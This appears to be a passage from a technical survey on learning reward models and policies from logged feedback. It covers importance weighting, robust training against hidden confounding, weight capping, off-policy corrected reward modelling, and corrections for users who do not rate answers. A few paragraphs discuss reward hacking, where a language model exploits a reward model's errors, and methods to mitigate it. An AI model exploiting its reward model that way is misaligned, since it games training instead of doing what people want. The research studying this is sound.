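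In the example with two answer styles, with $\Gamma=2$ and weights that average correctly, two developers with the same log would deploy different models if they chose different baselines. A developer whose baseline is the old model would keep it, because no alternative is sure to do better. The most promising alternative, answering easy prompts briefly and hard ones in detail, could have an approval rate 0.005 lower. A developer whose baseline is to answer everything briefly would keep doing that, because the same alternative could have an approval rate 0.045 lower. But answering everything briefly could have an approval rate 0.14 lower than the old model's. The old model is usually the sensible baseline for logged feedback, because the log measures its approval rate directly.

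Kallus and Zhou prove that their method does no harm under certain conditions. With high probability, the true regret is at most the worst-case regret on the log plus an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If the baseline is one of the policies under consideration, the minimum worst-case regret is at most zero, because choosing the baseline gives a regret of zero. With high probability, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the baseline, apart from the error term, and it is better if the minimum is far enough below zero.

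The guarantee requires the true weights to lie inside the uncertainty set, so it fails if $\Gamma$ is too small. The ratings must also be bounded, the policies must not be too complex, and every action must have a true propensity of at least some number $\nu$. The error term is proportional to $1/\nu$. For two answer styles, $\nu$ might be 0.1, which multiplies the error term by 10. For exact responses, $\nu$ might be $10^{-40}$, which would make the error term too large for the guarantee to be useful. A developer can therefore use the guarantee only for choices between broad kinds of answers.

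### The hormone-therapy study

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the hormone replacement data described earlier. They learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and used data from 13,594 women in the randomised trial to estimate how well those rules would do. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, with an artificial bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits. The baseline was to treat nobody. The table shows the estimated regret, in points of blood pressure, for two sizes of bonus.

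| $\Gamma$ | Bonus of 0.93 | Bonus of 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.24 | −0.18 |
| 1.13 | +0.08 | −0.22 |
| 1.20 | −0.47 | +0.21 |
| 1.28 | +0.02 | +0.51 |
| 7.4 | 0 | 0 |

With a bonus of 0.93, which Kallus and Zhou chose as a favourable case, a rule that allowed for almost no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. The robust rule did better at $\Gamma=1.20$ and treated nobody at $\Gamma=7.4$. The theory predicts this pattern, but the improvement appeared only for $\Gamma$ between about 1.15 and 1.25.

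With a bonus of 1.43, the rule that allowed for little confounding was beneficial. Allowing for more, with a larger $\Gamma$, made the rule harmful before the method returned to the baseline. This is surprising because the method is supposed to avoid harm. Its guarantee, however, allows for sampling error and applies to the population in the observational study, not to the women who joined the trial. The guarantee also assumes that the computer finds the best policy, which Kallus and Zhou's gradient method cannot ensure.

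The trial estimates may also be too noisy to settle the matter. Kallus and Zhou gave every woman in the trial a weight of 2 and did not normalise, although 50.2% of them received treatment. If the average blood pressure was around 130 and they did not centre the values first, this slight imbalance alone would shift the estimated regret of treating everyone by about 1 point, which is more than any regret in the table.

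## Keeping extreme weights from dominating

Worst-case training guards against wrong selection probabilities, but even correct ones can give a few records too much influence. Capping, flattening or penalising the weights reduces the resulting noise but adds bias, because it restores part of the imbalance the weights were correcting.

### Why large weights make learning unstable

Any flexible model fits some of the noise in its training data. *Rademacher complexity* measures how much noise it could fit. Give every record a random sign, +1 or −1, find the model whose predictions best match the signs, and average the match over many draws. Tanimoto uses a weighted version, in which a record with weight 10 counts ten times:

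$$\mathfrak R_w=\frac1N\,E\Big[\sup_\theta\sum_{n=1}^N s_n\,w_n\,f_\theta(x_n)\Big],$$

where $s_n$ is the random sign, $w_n$ the weight and $f_\theta(x_n)$ the prediction for record $n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no model's true weighted loss exceeds its weighted loss on the log by more than

$$2\,\mathfrak R_w+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $c$ is the largest weighted loss that one record can have. (Tanimoto prints a slightly smaller constant in the second term, but the inequality behind the proof gives this one.) The bound requires a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, which is true of the Bradley–Terry loss.

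For a linear model the first term has a simple form. Let $f_\theta(x)=\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ has length at most $B$ and $x$ has length at most $X$. In a reward model, $x$ could be the difference between the features of the two responses. The best match to the signs comes from pointing $\theta$ along the signed sum of the records, so the match equals $B$ times the length of that sum. When the length is squared, the products of different records average zero because their signs are independent. Only the squared weights remain:

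$$\mathfrak R_w\le\frac BN\sqrt{E\Big\|\sum_n s_nw_nx_n\Big\|^2}\le\frac{BX}{N}\sqrt{E\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

If the weights average 1, the right-hand side is roughly $BX$ divided by the square root of the effective sample size. In the two-style example, weighting cuts the effective number of detailed answers from 450 to 178, which raises this part of the bound by 59%.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a similar bound for weighted reward models, which grows in proportion to the largest weight, $W$. The error still falls to zero as the log grows, but keeping the same bound takes about $W^2$ times as much data. For example, a 1% change per token can produce a weight of 145 over 500 tokens. If that were the largest weight, keeping the same bound would take about 21,000 times as many records. Both results are upper bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller.

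Statisticians often recommend *cross-fitting*, which means estimating the propensities on one part of the data and applying them to another. In Tanimoto's simulations, cross-fitting raised the error of the doubly robust network from 0.66 to 3.94 with 20,000 records and from 16.6 to 162 with 500 records. Tanimoto attributes this to cross-fitting's tendency to produce extreme weights.

### Capping, flattening and shrinking

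The simplest remedy is to replace every weight above some limit $M$ with $M$, which *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes as accepting controlled bias to reduce variance. In the two-style example, capping the weights at 5 halves the weight of the fifty detailed answers to easy prompts:

$$\frac{5\times40+1.25\times200}{5\times50+1.25\times400}=\frac{450}{750}=0.60 .$$

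The effective sample size rises from 178 to 300, but the estimated approval rate for detailed answers falls from 0.65 to 0.60. Brief answers have no weight above 5, so their estimate stays at 0.60 and the lead for detailed answers disappears.

The cap reduces the standard error from 0.031 to 0.025 but adds a bias of 0.05, so here it increases the mean squared error. It would reduce the mean squared error only if the log had fewer than about 130 prompts, with six or seven detailed answers to easy prompts.

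Developers should normalise after capping, because capped weights no longer add up to the number of prompts. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, dividing the weighted total by the 1,000 prompts gives detailed answers an approval rate of 0.45. If approval counts as 0 and disapproval as −1, the same calculation gives −0.30, which corresponds to an approval rate of 0.70. Dividing by the sum of the capped weights gives an approval rate of 0.60 under either scoring.

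Other methods shrink weights more smoothly. With $w$ as the original weight:

- Flattening uses $w^\eta$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At 0 all weights are equal.
- Relative weighting compares the target with a mixture of the log and the target, which gives $w/(\alpha+(1-\alpha)w)$. The result never exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$.
- Adding a constant $\gamma$ to the logging probability gives $\pi/(\pi_0+\gamma)$.
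- Shrinkage uses $\lambda w/(\lambda+w^2)$. Unlike a cap, it reduces the very largest weights almost to zero. With $\lambda=100$, a weight of 10 becomes 5 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 0.1.

The table applies each method to the two-style example and normalises the results.

| Method | Effective number of detailed answers | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 178 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
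| Cap of 5 | 300 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Shrinkage, $\lambda=100$ | 297 | 0.601 | 0.632 |
| Relative, $\alpha=0.9$ | 285 | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| Added constant, $\gamma=0.1$ | 277 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
| Flattening, $\eta=0.5$ | 366 | 0.578 | 0.708 |
| Equal weights | 450 | 0.533 | 0.791 |

Detailed answers come out ahead only with the full weights. Their lead depends on the fifty rare answers, so any method that limits the influence of those answers moves the result back towards that of the raw log. A developer who uses one of these methods should repeat the calculation at several settings and check whether the ranking changes.

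If several models produced the log, a developer can reduce variance without adding this kind of bias. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that gives less influence to records from models whose weighted ratings vary more. If that variance is 4 for one model and 100 for another, each record from the first counts 25 times as much as a record from the second.

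### Weights built on uncertain probabilities

These methods treat a weight of 20 the same way whether the developer saved the logging probability or guessed it. *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adjusts each weight according to how uncertain its logging probability is. The paper studies recommender systems, where the largest weights were also the least reliable.

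Suppose that the true logging probability is between $e^{-u}$ and $e^{u}$ times the estimate. For each record, they choose a multiplier $\phi$ that minimises the worst-case value, over that range, of an upper bound on the mean squared error. If a normalising constant in their formula is set to 1, the multiplier is

$$\phi=\min\left\{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda e^{-u}+w^2e^{u}},\ \frac{2}{e^{u}+e^{-u}}\right\},$$

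where $\lambda$ sets how much bias matters relative to variance. With no uncertainty this is the shrinkage rule above. The table shows the adjusted weight, $\phi w$, for $\lambda=100$.

| Estimated weight | Probability known exactly | Known within a factor of 1.22 | Known within a factor of 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.51 | 2.78 |

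More uncertainty lowers the weight of 20, where noise is the main danger, but raises the weight of 5, where underestimating the true weight is a bigger danger than noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three recommendation datasets whose test items came from randomised trials. The table gives the share of top recommendations that were correct. The last two columns show results for simpler rules that always raise or always lower uncertain weights.

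| Dataset | No weights | Capped weights | Uncertainty-aware | Always raise | Always lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (music) | 0.282 | 0.281 | 0.287 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Coat (fashion) | 0.280 | 0.276 | 0.288 | 0.266 | 0.269 |
| KuaiRec (video) | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.864 |

Capped weights did slightly worse than no weights on all three. The uncertainty-aware weights did best, though by a small margin on two. Always raising uncertain weights did badly. It is a crude form of worst-case reweighting, since it ignores whether the model predicts the record well.

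In a simulation where the old policy nearly always chose the same items, the uncertainty-aware estimate of a policy's value had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.088 using the true propensities and 15.8 using unadjusted estimated propensities. When the old policy spread its choices more evenly, the true propensities gave the lower error, 0.002 against 0.004. Correct weights can therefore produce larger errors than biased ones when overlap is poor. Neither this method nor Tanimoto's uncertainty set protects against hidden confounding.

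Later work has concentrated on smoother ways of limiting weights and on why they help. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) places capping, added constants and several other methods in one family. If ratings run from 0 to 1, every method in the family can lower a record's contribution to a policy's estimated value but never raise it. Without normalisation, these methods therefore lower the estimate more for policies that rely more on rare responses, and training keeps the policy closer to the old model. This pessimism helps when choosing a policy because it guards against picking one that looks good thanks to a few lucky records. The benefit doesn't carry over to training a reward model, where the weights multiply losses and a cap only reduces the influence of rare responses.

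Experiments don't clearly show which method is best. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) points out that earlier comparisons changed the training objective along with the weights, so either could explain the results. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a cap of 0.5 worked best. At that cap, every record that the new policy would produce at least half as often as the old one gets the same weight, and the rest get less. The weights then mainly reduce the influence of responses that the new policy has largely stopped producing. Removing the weights altogether made the policy's estimated value worse.

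In reinforcement learning for reasoning, by contrast, removing importance weights often improves results. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) attribute this, too, to pessimism. They argue that the unweighted objectives lead to a more conservative model than they appear to.

### Penalising large weights during worst-case training

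Worst-case training and weight regularisation can work against each other. Worst-case training often increases the weights of rare records that already have large weights, while Tanimoto's limit on the average squared weight, $C$, restricts large weights.

A limit $C$ on the average squared weight can exclude the true propensities. For detailed answers in the two-style example, the average squared weight at the true propensities is 12.5. If the developer sets $C=10$ and the other propensities are right, the old model's probability of giving a detailed answer to an easy prompt has to be at least 0.114. Based on the log alone, that probability could be anywhere from 0.076 to 0.128, so the limit narrows the range to 0.114 to 0.128 and excludes the true value of 0.1. The approval rate for detailed answers then appears to lie between 0.631 and 0.640, but it is really 0.65. A developer can check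 for this before training by calculating the average squared weight at the nominal propensities. If it is above $C$, the set excludes the developer's best estimate.

Tanimoto acknowledges that the restriction may increase the misspecification error. In the experiments, a penalty of $\beta$ times the average squared weight replaced the fixed limit. For each record, the worst-case step then maximizes roughly $w^2(e^2-\beta)$, where $e$ is the outcome model's error on that record. A larger weight increases this quantity only if $e^2$ is greater than $\beta$. In the simulations with additive noise, the noise variance was 1 and the smallest $\beta$ was 10. Once the outcome models were reasonably accurate, the step meant to find harmful propensities therefore probably assigned smaller weights to most records. The improvements at 10,000 and 20,000 records more likely came from more even weights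 than from protection against harmful propensities.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

The most direct test of importance weights in RLHF is Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). It uses the weights for response pairs derived earlier to retrain the reward model as the language model changes:

1. Train a reward model in the usual way, with equal weights on all pairs.
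2. Train the language model against this reward model for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate how likely the current language model is to give each logged response, and retrain the reward model on the same pairs with the new weights.
4. Make the current language model the new reference for the penalty on moving away, and reset the optimiser and the value function, which predicts future reward during training.
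5. Repeat from step 2.

The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the reference model's over the new model's responses. The penalty mainly keeps the language model where the reward model is accurate. After reweighting, that region should be around the current model, so the reference model moves there too. The loop needs no new responses or judgements.

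Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. With unflattened weights, it came close to the best possible policy in three stages, while ordinary training stalled. This supports the theory in a case where the reward model is too simple and overlap is good.

For language models, the table gives win rates against the reference responses, as judged by a large reward model. The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs.

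| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, three stages raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary training.

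They also tested weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which multiplies the DPO loss by the new model's probabilities without dividing by the old model's. This adjustment is correct only if the old model was equally likely to give every response. WPO beat DPO on summaries with three of the four models but did worse on both chat tests.

### How much the weights contributed

Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights in their language-model experiments with $\eta=0.001$. If the new model makes each token in a pair of 106-token responses about 1.27 times as likely as the old model did, the pair becomes about $e^{50}$ times as likely. Its full weight is then about $5\times10^{21}$, which flattening reduces to $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. If the pair instead becomes $e^{50}$ times less likely, the flattened weight is about 0.95.

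The main experiments also applied relative weighting with $\alpha=0.9$ before flattening. This caps the ratio at 10, which flattening reduces to $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, so no pair could count more than about 0.2% extra. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that $\eta=0.001$ roughly corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. For two 106-token responses, that would require an $\eta$ of about 0.005, so their weights were flatter than the geometric mean would make them.

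They also tried larger values of $\eta$, without relative weighting, in single runs with two stages.

| $\eta$ | Weight for a log-ratio of 50 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.16 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 4.48 | 72.2% |

Ordinary training reached 64.4% in the same comparison. Every setting beat it, but stronger weighting brought no further gain.

In the single-run comparison described earlier, moving only the KL reference raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while resetting only the value function and optimiser gave 60.0%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, which is 1.1 and 4.2 points higher than moving the reference alone. Across the three runs in the main experiment, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for two stages and 1.7 for three, so the 1.1-point difference could easily be chance.

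Ordinary training with a weaker penalty did not match the full method, so the moving reference does more than loosen the penalty. The remaining gain could come from retraining the reward model. A second reward model trained on the same pairs makes somewhat different random errors, so a language model that has learned to exploit the first one's errors loses some of its advantage. Testing this would require running the same loop with $\eta=0$, which Ackermann and colleagues did not report.

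A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), leaves the question open. It repeated the summary task with Pythia 1B and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, Dr.GRPO. Dr.GRPO's final win rate was 21.0% without OCRM and 57.6% in a single run with it. But Dr.GRPO alone had averaged 55.8% at its best point before getting worse, so OCRM may mainly have prevented the later collapse. The follow-up did not test the loop with equal weights either.

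Ono and colleagues did better with a method that needs no logging probabilities. For each new response, it calculates the smallest change to the reward model that would switch the response from better than average to worse. Responses that a small change would switch get less influence on training. This method reached 60.0% alone and 62.3% with OCRM. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also avoids importance weights. It feeds the language model's internal states to the reward model so that the scores can adjust as the language model changes.

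When training maximises reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal language model's importance weights are proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. A developer could therefore calculate weights from rewards instead of from two language models' probabilities. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves regret bounds for weights of this kind in a simplified setting, including for a practical version that takes the rewards from a fixed earlier model. These weights can still be extreme. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in most of Ackermann and colleagues' Pythia experiments, a reward difference of 1 changes the weight by a factor of about 500 million.

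## When users choose whether to give feedback

The weights described so far correct for which answers the old model wrote. In a deployed product, the user then makes a second selection by rating the answer, copying it or doing nothing. No system computed the probability of that choice, so a developer can only estimate it, and whether the estimate is useful depends on why some users do nothing.

### Two reasons for silence

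Suppose a model gives detailed answers to 500 easy prompts and 500 hard ones. As before, 80% of users like the answers to easy prompts and 50% like the answers to hard ones, so the true approval rate is 0.65. Users can press thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neither.

If the feedback rate depends only on prompt difficulty, users might rate 10% of answers to easy prompts and 40% of answers to hard ones, whether or not they like the answers. If it depends instead on their opinion of the answer, they might rate 10% of the answers they like and 40% of those they dislike. The table shows the expected log in each case.

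| Silence depends on | Easy: up / down | Hard: up / down | Raw approval | Weighted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 40 / 10 | 100 / 100 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Opinion | 40 / 40 | 25 / 100 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

In the first row, weights of 10 for easy prompts and 2.5 for hard ones recover the true rate. In the second row, people rated 16% of the easy answers and 25% of the hard ones, so the developer uses weights of 6.25 and 4, which hardly change the estimate. The correct weights are 10 for every thumbs-up and 2.5 for every thumbs-down, but the developer can't calculate them without knowing how many of the users who gave no feedback liked their answers.

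Statisticians call the first case *missing at random* and the second *missing not at random*. We can't tell from the log which one applies. Let $m$ be the share of users who like an answer, $q_1$ the probability that such a user rates it, and $q_0$ the same probability for users who dislike it. We can estimate only $mq_1$ and $(1-m)q_0$ from the log, which is not enough to determine the three unknowns. For easy prompts in the second row, the log contains 40 thumbs-up, 40 thumbs-down and 420 silent users. Those counts are equally consistent with an approval rate of 0.5, if everyone is equally likely to respond, and with the true rate of 0.8. Without further assumptions, the rate could be anything from 0.08 to 0.92.

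### When silence changes the ranking of answers

A wrong approval rate doesn't always damage a reward model. Among people who respond, the odds of approval are

$$\frac{m}{1-m}\times\frac{q_1}{q_0}.$$

A reward model that predicts ratings with the logistic function therefore learns a score that is off by $\log(q_1/q_0)$. In the example this is $\log(0.1/0.4)$, or −1.39, for every answer. Shifting every score equally doesn't change the differences between them, so the model could still rank answers to the same prompt correctly while badly underestimating how much people like them.

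Training suffers when the ratio $q_1/q_0$ differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose 70% of users like an answer that corrects their mistake, and 60% like one that agrees with them. Users who like the correction rate it 5% of the time, users who dislike it rate it 20% of the time, and all users rate the agreeable answer 20% of the time. The correction then gets 37% approval among its ratings, and the agreeable answer gets 60%. The true reward gap of 0.44 in favour of the correction becomes a gap of 0.94 against it. Weighting by each answer's overall response rate does not help, because all ratings of the same answer get the same weight.

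### Correcting mistaken clicks

Some users who give feedback press the wrong button. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training reward models on ordinary user feedback, corrects for these errors and also weights each piece of feedback by the inverse of the user's probability of responding.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, set out a correction of this kind for ratings of single responses. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a person who likes an answer leaves a negative rating, and $\nu$ the probability that a person who dislikes it leaves a positive one. If $\ell_1$ is the loss when the true opinion is positive and $\ell_0$ the loss when it is negative, the corrected losses for a recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down are

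$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu},\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0-\nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

For a person who likes the answer, the average corrected loss is $(1-\mu)\tilde\ell_1+\mu\tilde\ell_0$, which simplifies to $\ell_1$. The same calculation gives $\ell_0$ for a person who dislikes it, so the errors cancel on average.

Dividing each rated answer's corrected loss by its estimated response probability $\hat e(x)$ handles both problems at once:

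$$\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{rated}}\frac{\tilde\ell_{y_i}(x_i)}{\hat e(x_i)}.$$

This removes the bias under strict conditions. The response probabilities must be correct and above zero for every kind of answer. The error rates must be correct and add up to less than 1, because at exactly 1 the ratings carry no information about opinions. People's opinions also must not affect whether they respond, among answers with the same recorded features. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) combines the same two corrections for recommender systems. Its bias theorem also requires that every rating have an above-zero probability of appearing and that the estimated error rates add up to less than 1. It assumes that ratings appear independently of one another, each with its own probability.

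Error rates are hard to estimate from the log. If 80% of people like an answer, $\mu=0.05$ and $\nu=0.15$, then 79% of ratings are positive. The correction recovers the true rate, since $(0.79-0.15)/0.8=0.80$. A developer who swapped the two error rates would get $(0.79-0.05)/0.8=0.925$ from the same ratings. Pan and colleagues note that noisy feedback alone generally cannot determine these rates, so they assume the developer has a few clean labels. They train a network to estimate error rates for each prompt and response, choosing rates that make the corrected ratings resemble the clean labels on similar text.

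They tested this by adding errors to 95% of the training data and keeping 5% clean. They measured performance with $R^2$, the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model explains, which is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the average. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, $R^2$ was −0.19 without correction, 0.10 with a single error rate for all records, and 0.34 with separate rates. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 0.65, 0.69 and 0.80. The simulated error rates depended only on the prompt and response, which favours a method that estimates them from the same text.

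Clean labels correct the bias caused by silence only if they cover silent users. In the example where silence depends on opinion, nobody pressed the wrong button, so a developer who checked back with the people who had left ratings would find no errors, and the estimate would stay at 0.35. Clean labels for a random sample of all thousand answers would give an estimate close to 0.65.

### Learning from copies alone

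Many products record only positive signals. A user who copies an answer probably likes it, but a user who doesn't copy it may like it too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for this case called ImplicitRM. They observe that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy conversational replies, however much they like them. The method therefore treats a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

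$$Y=Y^*\times T,$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the answer and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on a good answer. A copy appears only when both are 1.

This sorts every record into one of four groups. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that a user likes the answer and $t$ the estimated probability that a user is inclined to act. The table gives each group's probability when there is no copy, omitting a small constant that Wang and colleagues add to the formulas. The last column uses $p=0.6$ and $t=0.5$.

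| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to act | Probability if not copied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, active | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, active | No | Yes | $(1-p)\,t/(1-pt)$ | 0.29 |
| Positive, passive | Yes | No | $p\,(1-t)/(1-pt)$ | 0.43 |
| Negative, passive | No | No | $(1-p)(1-t)/(1-pt)$ | 0.29 |

Every copied answer belongs to the positive, active group. Training then repeats four steps:

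1. Two small networks on top of a frozen language model estimate $p$ and $t$ for each prompt and response.
2. The formulas turn these estimates into group probabilities.
3. The preference network trains on the group probabilities as fractional labels. In the example, an uncopied answer counts as 0.43 of a liked answer and 0.57 of a disliked one.
4. The action network trains in the same way. The same answer counts as 0.29 of an active user and 0.71 of a passive one.

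During each update the group probabilities stay fixed, so neither network can lower its loss by changing its own labels.

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference network's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. The proof takes the probability that a user likes the answer given whether they copied it, and averages over both cases to get the overall probability of liking it. But the correct group probabilities depend on this overall probability, which the reward model is supposed to learn.

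### Why liking and copying are hard to separate

The log determines only the product $pt$, the rate at which people copy a given kind of answer. A copy rate of 0.3 fits $p=0.6$ and $t=0.5$, $p=0.3$ and $t=1$, or $p=1$ and $t=0.3$. Training can settle on any of these. With $p=0.6$ and $t=0.5$, for example, the average label for the preference network is $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.43=0.6$, so the estimate doesn't change. The same holds for every other pair whose product is 0.3.

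The objective is also symmetric. Swapping $p$ and $t$ only swaps the two networks' losses, and the networks have the same inputs and architecture, so nothing in the objective makes one learn what people like and the other what they copy. Suppose both estimates started at 0.5 for an answer with a copy rate of 0.3, and each update set them exactly to their average labels. They would stay equal and settle at $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, whatever the true approval rate. Real networks share parameters across many answers, which may favour one split over another, but that split then depends on the form of the networks.

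The derivation also assumes that $Y^*$ and $T$ are independent given the prompt and response. Without this assumption, the formula for the preference labels is still correct if $t$ is the copying rate among users who like the answer. Users who dislike an answer don't copy it whether or not they were inclined to act, so only the behaviour of those who like it affects the log. The developer's difficulty is finding $t$. If they knew that people copy half of the answers they like, a copy rate of 0.3 would imply an approval rate of 0.6, and they wouldn't need the four groups.

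Wang and colleagues' experiments violate the independence assumption. They simulate copies from datasets with known ratings, setting the probability of acting to 1 for liked answers and 0.5 for disliked ones. The 0.5 has no effect on the log, for the reason just given, and at this stage every liked answer produces a copy. They then randomly hide or restore copies until a chosen share of liked answers shows one. As they describe it, this step does not depend on the prompt or the response, so the simulation seems to lack the difference between factual questions and conversation that motivated the method.

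### ImplicitRM against weighting

The table gives $R^2$ on answers with known ratings for some of the methods Wang and colleagues compared. UltraFeedback is a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
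| LaGAM | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| SelectMix | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets. The weighting and doubly robust methods were at a disadvantage because they counted every uncopied answer as disliked, and weighting can't correct a wrong label. LaGAM and SelectMix, which allow for some uncopied answers being liked, came closer to ImplicitRM. The results are weak evidence of how weighting would do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where people record their dislikes.

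It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the four groups. In one test, Wang and colleagues removed the positive, passive group and rescaled the other probabilities. Every uncopied answer then counts as fully disliked, so the preference network's loss is identical to the loss with no correction. The two should score about the same, but the reported $R^2$ was 0.68 with the group removed and 0.55 with no correction on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 0.45 and 0.15 on UltraFeedback. Something else, perhaps the learning rate or when training stopped, must explain this difference, which is more than half of ImplicitRM's gain over no correction on each dataset.

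Wang and colleagues also tested freezing the action network, and $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the inclination to act varies between answers, but a network frozen at the wrong average rate could cause the same drop.

$R^2$ exaggerates the harm when users copy only a random share of the answers they like. If they copy a tenth of them, an uncorrected model learns probabilities a tenth of their true size, so its $R^2$ is very low even though it ranks the answers correctly. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's $R^2$ was about 0.65 higher than the uncorrected model's when a tenth of liked answers were marked as copied, and about 0.10 higher when nine-tenths were.

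Reinforcement learning is less sensitive to this error. GRPO, which Wang and colleagues used to train language models on the reward models, compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. It usually also divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels a constant factor. The correction did make the trained models safer. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 on the HarmBench safety test with ImplicitRM, 0.88 with the stabilised doubly robust method and 0.84 with no correction. If copies went missing at random, correcting the overall copy rate probably explains little of that gain.

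### Limiting the effect of opinion on responding

A developer who can't justify a model of why people respond can instead limit how much their opinions matter. The robust training method of Sahoo and colleagues, described earlier for health surveys, rests on this kind of limit. For an answer with recorded features $x$ and a user with opinion $y$, they assume

$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{P(\text{responds}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{responds}\mid x)}\le\Gamma .$$

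Edmonds and colleagues point out that this $\Gamma$ limits how strongly outcomes affect who enters the sample, whereas the $\Gamma$ in the marginal sensitivity model limits how strongly they affect which treatment people get. For feedback, the "treatment" is the answer the old model gave. Both effects can occur in a log of voluntary ratings. If hidden causes could change one part of a record's weight by a factor of 1.5 and the other by a factor of 2, the whole weight could be wrong by a factor of 3.

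Feedback logs suit this approach because the product usually records the answers that nobody rated. The developer can therefore measure the overall response rate for each kind of prompt and answer, and $\Gamma$ only has to cover the effect of opinion on whether people respond. The earlier formula for the approval rate of unseen answers applies here too, with $m$ now the approval rate among people who responded. For the example in which silence depends on opinion, it gives these ranges.

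| $\Gamma$ | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.65 |
| No limit | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.07 to 0.86 |

The range includes the true rate of 0.65 only once $\Gamma$ reaches 2.5. On easy prompts, people who dislike an answer respond 40% of the time, which is 2.5 times the average of 16%. A developer who is confident that unhappy users are at least as likely to respond as happy ones can rule out rates below 0.35, which leaves a range of 0.35 to 0.65.

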